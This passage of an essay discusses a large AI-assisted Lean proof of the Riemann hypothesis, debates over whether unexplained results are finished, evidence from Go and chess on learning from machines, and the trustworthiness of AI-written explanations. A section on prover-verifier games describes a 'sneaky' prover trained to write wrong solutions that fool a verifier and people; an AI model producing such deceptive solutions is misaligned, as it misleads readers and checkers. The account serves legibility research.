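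The proof was checked much more thoroughly than a journal could check a long paper. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that checking usually takes months. But nobody had to learn any number theory from the proof to check it.

### Why someone still has to read the statement

Only the first of Buzzard's questions needs a person who knows the subject. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, warn that a Lean certificate shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement means what you think it means. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short enough to show how this could go wrong. Lean ignores anything after two dashes, so the notes on the right are only for the reader:

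```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ)                           -- take any complex number s
    (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)           -- where zeta is zero,
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))  -- ignoring -2, -4, -6, ...
    (_ : s ≠ 1),                      -- and ignoring 1;
  s.re = 1 / 2                        -- then its real part is 1/2
```

The fourth line excludes the trivial zeros, which are the values of *s* equal to −2(*n* + 1) for some *n* in ℕ, the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Without that line, the statement would be false, because −2 is a zero and its real part is not ½. That mistake would be as harmless as the one in the faulty Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem.

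Suppose someone typed ℂ, the complex numbers, instead of ℕ. Every complex number equals −2(*n* + 1) for some complex *n*, so the line would exclude every zero. The statement would then be true only because it no longer applied to anything. A student could prove it in a few lines, and every kernel would rightly accept the proof. Comparator wouldn't catch the mistake if its comparison file contained it too, so someone would have to notice the wrong letter.

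Human readers did catch a problem with this statement while people were still writing it. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version has an arbitrary one there. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts that David Loeffler's first formal version didn't exclude 1, and that Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the danger. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. It turned out to be about −0.977, so excluding 1 makes no difference.

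To know what Alpöge's 17 million lines prove, a person has to read about twenty lines, including the new statements about Dirichlet *L*-functions, and trust Mathlib's definitions of the functions. This ratio of reading to proof is unlikely to get more favourable.

### A readable proof with errors in it

On 20 November, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that also claimed to prove the generalized hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months, and Vakil had planned to wait another year before making it public. About eight hours later, according to Torres, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft.

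Masullo could presumably answer questions about any page of his draft, and his readers may learn something from it even if his proof fails. But the unreadable proof is much more useful to anyone who wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true.

### Attempts to make it readable

Alpöge's note did give specialists a hint about the idea, describing the new proof as a descendant of an argument Sergei Stepanov found in 1969. Stepanov's argument was a new way to prove results like the Riemann hypothesis about the number of points on a curve in a finite number system. He constructed a function that is zero many times over at each of those points, just as (*x* − 1)³ is zero three times over at 1. A function of limited complexity can have only so many zeros, which limits the number of points. The main obstacle to adapting this argument was that whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of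 a repeated zero, and much of the new work went into finding a substitute.

That falls well short of an explanation. According to Torres, Mathlib maintainer Filippo Nuccio thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide the day after the release and a 265-page version the day after that. He wrote it with Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, which presumably helped him add 101 pages in a day. The guide deals only with the zeta function.

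1. The central claim is an inequality, an upper limit on a weighted sum over the powers of primes.
2. Two further estimates are needed. The guide derives both from theorems that are already in the literature.
3. The Riemann hypothesis follows from the inequality and the two estimates.
4. The guide does not prove the inequality. It reduces it to thirteen numbered hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, and proves none of them outright.

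A reader can therefore learn how the argument ends, but has to rely on the Lean code for most of what comes before. Rubinstein lists what he still has to write up. The unfinished guide still seems useful, because a number theorist can pick one of the thirteen hypotheses to work on, which is far more manageable than starting with 175,187 files. The second version also works through the simplest case in full.

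Other people have built websites that map the proof. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* shows every file as a rectangle that visitors can click to read the code. It colours the files by area of mathematics, using a classifier whose labels match a language model's reading of the same file only about half the time. It also marks where each step in Alpöge's timeline seems to be, based on matches by a GitHub user who searched the code for likely names and read parts of it. The site grades these matches from clear to weak and labels them as one reader's interpretation. Rubinstein links to another site, by Bartosz Naskręcki, that combines a guide to the proof's route with a record of who has checked what. These maps can save a specialist a lot of searching, but she still has to work out the argument herself.

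The biggest improvement came on 25 November, when Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the whole Lean proof. Their compact edition has about 76,000 lines and their "readable" edition about 300,000, so both are less than 2% of the original's length. Alpöge had already admitted that his code was full of redundant material, and the rewrite confirmed it. The readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one, which is another reason to doubt that the shortest version of a proof is the easiest to understand.

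Rubinstein and Sutherland each checked the new proof. In Rubinstein's run, six kernels accepted the compact edition after five hours. Artificial Wasteland points out one small gap. The two proofs state their theorems in identical words but use different versions of Mathlib, and Sutherland says he has not formally checked that the underlying definitions are equivalent.

On 30 November, Lausson (2026) reported in *De 17 millions de lignes de code à 43 pages* that a Google employee had used Gemini to write a 43-page account of the proof in ordinary mathematical language. At the 50 pages a day assumed earlier, a mathematician could read it in less than a day. But no mathematician had reviewed it, and the Lean certificate doesn't cover prose that someone else's model wrote afterwards. The account might be an excellent summary or describe an argument that isn't in the code.

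By the next day, at least one outside expert, the number theorist Jack Thorne, was ready to discuss the proof in public. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear him. They could ask him questions, which they can't do with a map or a PDF.

People disagree about how long it will take to explain the proof. Alpöge expected much shorter arguments to follow fairly quickly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres quotes, wrote that mathematicians "won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean" and expected that distilling the ideas would take years. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede likewise argue that such a proof is not yet what mathematicians want. Alpöge was right about the length of the code, which fell by a factor of more than 200 in five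 days. Aaronson's estimate for the ideas still looks plausible, because Rubinstein's guide does not prove the central inequality.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution, but it won't pay for the Lean files alone. 自由時報 notes that a solution must have appeared in a qualifying publication at least two years earlier and be generally accepted by mathematicians.

### Tao's ordering

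The Riemann proof was one of three results that Alpöge announced that day, all obtained with heavy use of AI. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists them by how "digested" they were, starting with the best understood.

1. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved that the Euler equations for frictionless fluids can break down with no outside force. They had written a proof that people can read, and there was a Lean version too.
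2. Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the same for the Navier–Stokes equations, which goes further than OpenAI's September result because OpenAI's fluid needed an outside force. Tao called their paper "technically human-readable" and said that the general strategy was clear, but that it needed more work to become a properly written proof.
3. Alpöge's proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis existed only in Lean. From a very early look, Tao thought that it used the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a vast set of connections between number theory and other parts of mathematics.

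All three results came with Lean code, so Tao's order has little to do with confidence in their correctness. Part of the difference seems to be how familiar the approach was. The Navier–Stokes proof used one that experts had expected to work. It starts from an approximate solution, found by computer, that breaks down, and then shows that an exact solution lies nearby. Specialists could understand that plan before anyone had tidied up the paper, whereas they had to extract the plan of the Riemann hypothesis proof from its code.

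Tao expected this to be slow work, but pointed out that mathematicians could at least ask "a human author" for help. Alpöge can say what he was trying to do and why. But he wrote that Claude was the expert on parts of the argument, and that he was only paraphrasing a summary that might make no sense.

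## Is a result that nobody understands incomplete?

Mathematicians soon had little reason to doubt Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but many of them still felt that the job wasn't done. People had made the same complaint in September about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. It rests on a short argument:

1. Research aims at human understanding.
2. A bare result, meaning a correct answer released without an exposition, doesn't supply that understanding.
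3. So whoever releases a bare result has left the work unfinished.

### The case for understanding as the aim

The best-known defence of the first premise is *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), an essay by the topologist William Thurston. He started by asking how mathematicians "advance human understanding of mathematics" rather than how they prove theorems, because starting with proofs would take for granted that progress consists of proving theorems.

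One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved it with an enormous computer calculation, and the proof caused a long controversy. Thurston thought this was mainly because people wanted a proof they could understand, and had little to do with doubts about the theorem. He compared them to beginners who get a computer to print the first 10,000 primes and then realise that a list of answers isn't what they wanted.

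People often quote Thurston's essay without its context. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that he was replying to a 1993 article in which Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn criticised speculative mathematics, using as an example his geometrization theorem, whose proof he never fully published. So he was partly defending himself. He understood his proof but hadn't written all of it down, whereas Alpöge had every step in writing but didn't yet understand them all. In *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn complained that Thurston had steered the discussion away from the reliability of the written record. A 17-million-line Lean file would have fully met their demand for a reliable record without providing the understanding Thurston wanted.

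The September protest relied on the same premise. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) published a declaration signed by Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal. The declaration calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of "conceptual understanding and insight". In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found a new idea, which other mathematicians then spent years developing and simplifying. The signatories fear that AI companies will mass-produce solutions that lack such insight. More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September, so the premise is popular, but the declaration mostly asserts it without arguing for it.

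De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, argue for it in more detail. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which conveys ideas that experts can grasp, pass on to each other and use in further work. As long as people found the proofs, logical proofs were also intelligible. They conclude that OpenAI had produced an answer but not yet a solution, and compare it to the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that answers "42" to the question of life, the universe and everything. They note that the Clay Mathematics Institute itself says that a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding".

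The distinction is useful, but a definition can't establish the premise. Someone who only wanted to know whether the equations can break down has an answer, whether or not philosophers call it a solution. It is also hard to say when a proof has become intelligible, because that depends on the reader. Thurston recalls a 1980 workshop where he could explain some parts of his proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture first. For other parts, the reverse was true. The same text could fail De Toffoli and Duede's test this year and pass it in five years, once enough people have learned the background.

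Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) go further in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*. They argue that correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable, partly because some incorrect proofs have taught mathematicians a great deal, and infer that generating correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to mathematics. That seems too strong. The Riemann proof made a century of conditional theorems unconditional before anyone understood it, which is surely a contribution. Even Thurston concedes that people sometimes want a validated result "so that they can quote it and rely on it".

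### Objections to the first premise

Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but didn't sign it. *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so, to those who mainly want to understand and value problems because working on them helps. Gowers didn't want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament was wrong.

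He had described this spectrum 25 years earlier in an essay called *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*. In passages reproduced by the University of St Andrews, he wrote that progress in algebraic number theory often comes from cleverly combining many existing results, so a researcher needs to know what other people are doing. In graph theory, he wrote, anyone can immediately understand the basic object, a graph.

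For a researcher who cares mostly about solving problems, a result without an explanation may well be complete. She valued understanding because it led to solutions, and now she has the solution without it. She may feel cheated of the chance to work it out herself, but an explanation wouldn't help with that.

Lior Pachter, a computational biologist who spent 18 years in Berkeley's mathematics department, doubts that mathematicians act on the aim they profess. If they did, he argues in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (2026), they would nurture students and ideas with the great care that the declaration describes. He points to Julia Robinson, whom Berkeley kept from teaching mathematics for 35 years, and Karen Uhlenbeck, who was told during a job search that people did not hire women. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, makes a milder version of the point in *Two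 responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He agrees that mathematics is about understanding but says its institutions have rewarded papers for decades.

These criticisms of the profession are fair, but people can have an aim and pursue it badly. The criticisms are stronger evidence against the suggestion that AI companies have disturbed a system that was working well.

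Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a more direct challenge in the other response in the same post. He accepts that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that understanding has always been selective and in some sense a luxury. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood. The classification of finite simple groups took thousands of pages and decades of work, more than any individual can absorb. Nguyen also mentions GPS, which people can use to find their exact location without any expertise.

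Drivers can ignore how GPS works because engineers understand it. Mathematicians have relied on each other in much the same way. As a graduate student, Thurston was suspicious of people who cited results without proving them, until he found that he could ask about a result and someone would either explain it or tell him who could. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) quotes a 2010 comment in which he wrote that mathematics "only exists in a living community of mathematicians that spreads understanding". On the day of the Riemann release, nobody could have explained the whole proof.

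How much it matters that nobody understands a result depends on what people used to need an expert for. Often they wanted reassurance that the theorem was correct, and a Lean certificate now gives that more reliably than an expert could. At other times the theorem didn't quite fit their problem, and they needed to know which assumption they could drop. A certificate helps much less with that, though an AI system might be able to prove the version they need. If that became routine, mathematicians could get by with much less shared understanding than they have now.

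In *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) predicts that fewer economists will carry their discipline's central insights in their heads, because an AI will give them the right answer on request. He finds this disturbing but still expects enormous benefits for economics.

András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, objects to a different part of the September protests. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he argues that the purpose of mathematics is to advance public knowledge and understanding, not to make the process rewarding for researchers. He asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who value running experiments so much that they turn down a cure AI could find in weeks.

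The analogy works well against a ban on AI, which is what Juhász is attacking, but it is much less useful for deciding whether results need explanations. Patients can benefit from a cure they don't understand, whereas most of the people waiting for the Riemann proof were mathematicians who wanted its ideas. Juhász says that the techniques become available for study when an AI produces a readable proof "rather than a yes-or-no answer", so he also wants understanding, whether it comes from a person or an AI.

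So the first premise needs weakening. Understanding is one of the main things people want from research, but some people want only the answer, and for many purposes it is enough that somebody else understands. The topologist Najib Idrissi takes roughly this view in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026). He writes that knowing a statement is true has value, "sometimes enormous", even if the proof doesn't enlighten him. But if an AI settled a question that had bothered him for years and he still couldn't see why the answer was true, he wouldn't consider the work done.

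### Do bare results teach anyone anything?

The second premise is a claim about how people learn, so it should be testable, but there is little evidence from mathematics. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI proofs with human ones and finds that AI proofs cite more distant propositions, with an average distance of 111.2 against 86.3. The more complex the proposition, the more likely the AI was to use a different approach from the human author. The paper's prediction that such proofs will be harder to read is plausible, but it is inferred from how the proofs are built, not from observing readers.

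As a young man, Thurston proved dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the subject, and graduate students stopped studying it. People told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. He thought it still had interesting questions, and he blamed its decline on his papers, which assumed background that few readers had, and on the lack of credit left for anyone else.

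This is one man's recollection, but those papers contained proofs by a human author who understood them and could answer questions. If they could discourage a generation of students, a certificate with no exposition could presumably do the same.

Board games provide better data, because computers have been superhuman at them for longer and researchers can measure how well people play. A brilliant move by a machine that gives no reasons is a kind of bare result. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory. Over the next year and a half, professionals could study AlphaGo's games, including 50 it had played against itself, but they could see only the moves. In October 2017, the open-source program Leela Zero came out, and similar programs and teaching tools followed. These showed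 several candidate moves, an estimated chance of winning for each, and how the program expected the game to continue. Players could also try a move of their own and see how much it lowered their estimated chance of winning.

Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, used the gap between these two events to study what professionals had learned from. They collected 1.3 million moves that 357 Korean professionals had played between January 2014 and March 2020. For each one, they had Leela Zero choose a move in the same position and calculated how much lower the player's chance of winning was with the human's move. The average difference was about 3.5 percentage points.

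The gap between professionals and the machine hardly changed in the 19 months after AlphaGo's victory. It clearly narrowed after October 2017, but only in the first 50 moves of a game. Professionals showed no visible improvement in the middle of the game, where they were furthest behind.

Something else might have improved Korean Go around that time, so the researchers also looked at players doing compulsory military service, who had little time to study and no powerful computers. These players didn't improve. After October 2017, players with access to the programs narrowed the gap by 0.28 percentage points relative to the players in the military. Between AlphaGo's victory and that date, the equivalent figure was 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In 2015, before there were superhuman programs to learn from, military service had made no significant difference.

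Shin and colleagues conclude that professionals learned from the AI's "reasoning process" and not from its actions alone. Their evidence is consistent with this but doesn't quite establish it. The estimate for the earlier period is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the later one. Besides showing their reasoning, the new programs let anyone analyse any position at home, as often as they liked, whereas AlphaGo's published games were a small, fixed collection. Practice and fast feedback might explain much of the improvement.

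The word "reasoning" also overstates what the programs showed, which was numbers and sequences of moves. The output never included an explanation in words of why a move was good, so players had to work that out themselves.

Professional Go players seem to have worked out some of the reasons behind the AI's moves. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a later study of 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021, checked whether they had simply memorised those moves. About 60% of human moves differed from the AI's preferred move, and even those had improved after 2016. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from the AI's preferred line had also improved, although a memorised sequence would be useless there. Players also left familiar sequences earlier in the game. The study treats 2016 and 2017 as a single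 event, so it can't separate the effect of seeing the AI's moves from the effect of inspecting a program.

The date of the change is uncertain too. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly fights on different parts of the board depended on each other in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Today's professionals leave more of these fights unresolved at once, as the engines do. But the rise began after 2008, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals, and peaked between 2016 and 2019. The study measures style, not quality, so it doesn't contradict the other two studies, but it suggests that some of the change in how people play began before AlphaGo.

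### Teaching grandmasters a machine's ideas

Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to teach people a machine's ideas directly (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025). They used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had learned chess entirely by playing against itself. The program represents each position as long lists of numbers, and the researchers searched these for patterns that might correspond to ideas about how to play. They kept only patterns that seemed absent from human chess and that another program could learn from examples.

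In a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues report testing chess ideas from AlphaZero on four grandmasters. Each grandmaster worked through between 36 and 48 puzzles in three phases. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied puzzles together with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. All four did better in the last phase than in the first, although the teaching didn't succeed for every idea.

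The study had four players and no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement could be due to warming up or luck. Still, it shows what interpretation can involve. AlphaZero had been playing superhuman chess for years, but for people to learn these ideas, someone had to find them inside the program, discard the ones nobody could learn and choose examples that showed the rest clearly. The lessons consisted of those examples, so an explanation may not always need much prose.

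The method may also miss the machine's best ideas. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) looked for familiar concepts, such as control of the centre, inside another program of grandmaster strength. It detected them with up to 85% accuracy in the program's early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. If research systems are similar, the ideas that matter most could be the hardest to put into human terms.

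Together, these studies show that experts can learn from a machine that is better than they are, and they suggest that seeing more than its final choice helps. But mathematical research is very different from the settings studied. A Go professional plays thousands of similar openings and soon learns whether a new idea works, whereas the Riemann hypothesis needs to be proved only once. Better play is also only indirect evidence of understanding, and none of the studies compared a written explanation with no explanation.

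A formal proof also differs from an AlphaGo move in a way that weakens the second premise. AlphaGo's moves came without the calculations behind them, whereas a Lean proof includes every logical step. Its readers therefore have too much information and too little guidance. Even a bare result can quickly lead to understanding if it is short enough to study, as the Jacobian counterexample did.

An exposition also might not give people all the understanding they used to get from working on a problem. When Gowers was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by writing down the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which in turn differ by 6 and 6. He noticed that taking differences of *n*th powers repeatedly always leads to a constant, which is 1 × 2 × ⋯ × *n*. This didn't help him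 prove the theorem, but when he later met difference sequences in lessons, he understood them much better than he would have otherwise.

The economist Joshua Gans makes a similar point about libraries in *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026). He recalls that people looking for one book used to find a better one on the same shelf, which no longer happens when they look things up online. Attaching a clear paper to the answer cannot restore that kind of learning.

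### Who has to finish the work?

Even if both premises are true for many results, it doesn't follow that those results are "unfinished" in the sense that the person who released them failed to do something she owed. The premises show only that there is more worth doing. Idrissi, who says that such work isn't finished, adds that somebody has to explain it and needs time and recognition for doing so, but he doesn't say that this has to be whoever found the result.

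Mathematicians have always released unfinished work, and they are usually glad of it. Riemann published his hypothesis without a proof, and keeping it to himself would have been a great loss. Some people think AI has changed only the order of events. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), the mathematician Scott Armstrong holds, with Gowers, that people will understand an AI-generated proof some weeks after it appears, rather than before. The essay itself argues that acceptance should wait until the explanation exists. But if understanding reliably follows within weeks, an unexplained result is no more objectionable than an unrefereed preprint.

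Some results will take much longer to interpret, as Aaronson expects of the Riemann proof. A long delay is a reason to help with the interpretation, but not obviously a reason to hold back the result.

Looking back on his geometrization theorem, Thurston thought the two worst outcomes would have been to keep the discovery to himself or to present an unassailable theory that was hard to learn and had no practitioners to keep it alive. He was pleased to have avoided both.

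After his experience with foliations, he deliberately worked differently. He sent notes on his new subject to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, gave many talks, and was slow to publish proofs of everything he knew how to prove. Other mathematicians found their own proofs, which led to further mathematics. Finishing everything himself might therefore have been a mistake, since his readers needed to learn his way of thinking from him and could do much of the rest themselves.

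An AI company that publishes a Lean file supplies every step of the proof but leaves others to find the way of thinking behind it. That alone doesn't give the company a duty to do more. It would have one if nobody else could do the work. This is true of the process record, since only the company has the logs, but other people can generally write the exposition. The company might also have a duty if it claims credit for finished work, which is roughly the idea behind Tao's rule that authors should be able to give a clear talk on what they publish.

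A third possibility is that an unexplained result does harm. If a proof without an explanation removes the main reason to work on a problem, people may never find the ideas they would have found on the way. The company that released the proof would then have deprived the field of those ideas, even though it contributed a result. The declaration warns of this loss when it says that mass-produced answers "could destroy fertile ground".

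Juhász replies that most solved problems lead to new research, and that if reaching a goal does damage, perhaps the goal wasn't important. This is persuasive when people can find ideas in the solution, but less so when a proof puts everyone off, as Thurston thought his foliation papers did. So far the record is mixed. The Jacobian map and the Riemann proof both attracted people who wanted to explain them, but they concern some of the most famous problems in mathematics. A minor result that nobody bothers to explain would be a better test, though it is also less likely to have harmed anyone.

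### An oracle that answers yes or no

In 1999, the philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that could rule on the truth of any mathematical proposition. According to Weatherall and Wolfson's summary, Rav thought the oracle would fulfil one school's dream of mathematics but also destroy the subject, because mathematicians invent their methods and concepts while searching for proofs.

Imagine an oracle that answers every question truthfully but can say only yes or no. Someone asks it whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, that is, whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The oracle says yes.

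People who trust the oracle can now rely on the conjecture, which is enough for anyone who only wanted to know whether it was true. But they have no certificate to check and nothing to interpret. Mathematicians can search a 17-million-line proof for ideas, shorten it and lecture on it, but they can't do any of this with the word "yes". Most of the releases of 2026 are therefore much more useful than the oracle's answer, even when nobody can read them yet.

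However, the mathematicians can keep asking questions, such as whether the conjecture still holds if they leave out all the primes that end in 7, or every second prime. By finding out which changes make it fail, they could start to see what it depends on. Go professionals did something similar when they tried their own moves and watched how the estimated chance of winning changed.

They could also seek an explanation directly from the oracle, by asking whether any text of at most 20 pages would give Terence Tao, say, a satisfying understanding of why the conjecture is true. If the answer is no, nobody could owe Tao such a text, because it doesn't exist.

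If the oracle answers yes, they can ask for the first such text in alphabetical order, one character at a time. Twenty pages hold about 60,000 characters, and seven yes-or-no questions can identify one character out of 128. The whole text would take about 420,000 questions, or just under five days at one question a second. They would need to start again for a reader with a different background.

Suppose the oracle has an owner, who asks it whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, announces the answer and switches it off. Her answer is true, and everyone is better informed. Mathematicians could still reasonably resent her for switching the oracle off before they could question it themselves.

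## Explanations written by machines, and whether they can be trusted

The obvious way to get an explanation of a machine-made result is to ask an AI system for one, as the Institute for Advanced Study's advisory group wants companies to do before they release anything. The explanation can fail in two ways. Readers may be unable to follow it, which is a problem of *legibility*, or they may follow it easily without realising that it doesn't match what it is meant to describe, which is a problem of *fidelity*.

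Readers notice poor legibility straight away, but poor fidelity can go unnoticed for years because finding it requires someone to compare the explanation with the proof, or with the records of how the system found the proof.

### Code that checks and teaches little

In a talk to mathematicians, *Proofs and the tools they use*, Macbeth (2025) showed Lean proofs written by AI systems alongside versions she had cleaned up by hand. One proof was for a competition problem about whole numbers *x* and *y* with *y*² + 3*x*²*y*² = 30*x*² + 517. Her version takes three steps. The equation implies that *y*² is at most 517, so *y* is between −22 and 22, and the computer can try every value.

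The AI systems' proofs were also correct, but Macbeth found a lot of clutter in them, and much of one proof was irrelevant. Lean has commands called tactics that do routine steps automatically. One of them, `linarith`, can prove an inequality that follows from other inequalities by simple arithmetic. The systems used such tactics but did not make full use of them, and spelled out steps that the tactics would have handled. Macbeth thinks this happened because developers had trained the systems only to produce proofs, and had not rewarded short or good ones.

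She chose these examples to criticise them, and the systems are now old. She also expected that AI systems could trim the worst of the clutter with a little effort, and in November Anthropic's staff used Claude to cut the Riemann proof to less than 2% of its length. But she pointed out that even without the clutter, a theorem can have many proofs, and some are much easier to understand than others.

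Her own favourite style uses a few large steps, each of which calls a standard algorithm. She describes it as hard to write but easy to read. A 1983 Olympiad problem asks for a proof that *a*²*b*(*a* − *b*) + *b*²*c*(*b* − *c*) + *c*²*a*(*c* − *a*) is never negative when *a*, *b* and *c* are the sides of a triangle. Her proof is to write down

(*a* + *b* − *c*)(*c* + *a* − *b*)(*c* − *a*)² + (*b* + *c* − *a*)(*a* + *b* − *c*)(*a* − *b*)² + (*c* + *a* − *b*)(*b* + *c* − *a*)(*b* − *c*)²

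and then expand it and halve it. The unsquared brackets are all positive, because two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and squares are never negative. Halving the total gives exactly the expression in the problem. Anyone who can multiply out brackets can check this, but it gives no clue to how anyone would think of that formula. If developers rewarded models for this style, mathematicians would get proofs that are pleasant to check and still need explaining.

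Macbeth also quoted a "nightmare" that the mathematician Alex Kontorovich described in 2023, in which AI proves the Riemann hypothesis in a million lines of incomprehensible code and mathematicians spend the rest of their lives trying to understand it. Alpöge's first version was 17 times as long as the proof in Kontorovich's scenario.

### Rewarding solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Developers can train a model to write more legibly if they can score legibility. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI proposed using a weaker model as a stand-in for the human reader. They tested the idea on school maths problems with known answers.

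1. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a written solution was correct.
2. They trained a larger model, the prover, in two roles. In its "helpful" role it earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In its "sneaky" role it earned a reward for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier.
3. They trained the verifier again on a mixture of solutions from all the rounds so far, so that it learned to spot the sneaky prover's tricks.
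4. They repeated this for several rounds.

Suppose a baker fills three boxes with 12 rolls each and then drops five rolls. A helpful prover would write that 3 × 12 = 36 and 36 − 5 = 31. A sneaky prover might write that each box now holds 12 − 5 = 7 rolls, so 21 are left. The sneaky solution's arithmetic is correct, and its only mistake is to read "drops five rolls" as five from each box. Once the verifier has been trained on many wrong solutions like this, it gives lower scores to any solution that skips the step where such a mistake could occur, so the helpful prover can get a higher reward by spelling that step out.

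The researchers also asked people to judge solutions under a time limit. People found the solutions hard to evaluate when the prover had been trained only to get the right answer. With the new method, they became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions as training went on. This is encouraging because nobody had trained the models on these people's judgements. But people also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the method can also produce errors that people are more likely to miss.

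Making the prover's solutions legible reduced its accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the legible prover got about 60% of the problems right, compared with 80% for a prover trained only for correctness. If research systems lost accuracy in a similar way, a company would have to choose between solving more problems and explaining its solutions better.

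Kim and Lee argue that the company can avoid this choice by dividing the work between two models. They first train a solver to get as many answers right as it can. A separate translator then rewrites each solution so that a small verifier can check it, and loses reward if it changes the answer. This applies to wrong answers too, so the translator can't correct the solver's mistakes, and the verifier can catch them. On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right alone and 56.9% with its translator. A single model trained with roughly the 2024 method got 22.3%.

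So the tax isn't inevitable, at least on school problems with small models. Kim and Lee think part of the 2024 tax may have arisen simply because the prover couldn't reason privately before writing its solution. The samples became shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

Dividing the work suits mathematics well. A company could have one system find a proof in any form, Lean check it, and another system write it up. But Kim and Lee count a translation as "faithful" if it only ends with the same answer as the original. That is a reasonable start for a school problem, but it is almost no test for a theorem, because any text that ends by stating the theorem would pass, whatever argument came before.

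### Prose from formal proofs

A model given a complete formal proof only has to describe it. In *ProofTeller*, Jobanputra, Kovtunova and colleagues tested how well models do this. Automatic reasoning programs produced the proofs, which averaged about 20 steps and concerned cell biology, recipes and drone flights. Nine language models had to pick out the most important steps, summarise the reasoning and write a short message for a particular reader, such as a drone pilot. Two graduate students did the same tasks for comparison.

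The students chose important steps from throughout the proofs, while most of the models showed a strong bias toward steps near the conclusion. This bias weakens an explanation, because the last steps of a proof are often routine and the main idea may come much earlier. Tao made a similar complaint about AI write-ups of research mathematics.

Five people then rated texts by the students and by four of the models. The students' summaries were more readable and scored 4.80 for faithfulness, compared with 3.76 to 4.00 for the models' summaries. Among the models, a small version of Llama 3.1 scored highest for readability but lowest for faithfulness, while GPT-4.1 mini scored lowest for readability but tied for the highest faithfulness score. Four models are too few to show that the two qualities conflict, but readers shouldn't take one as a sign of the other.

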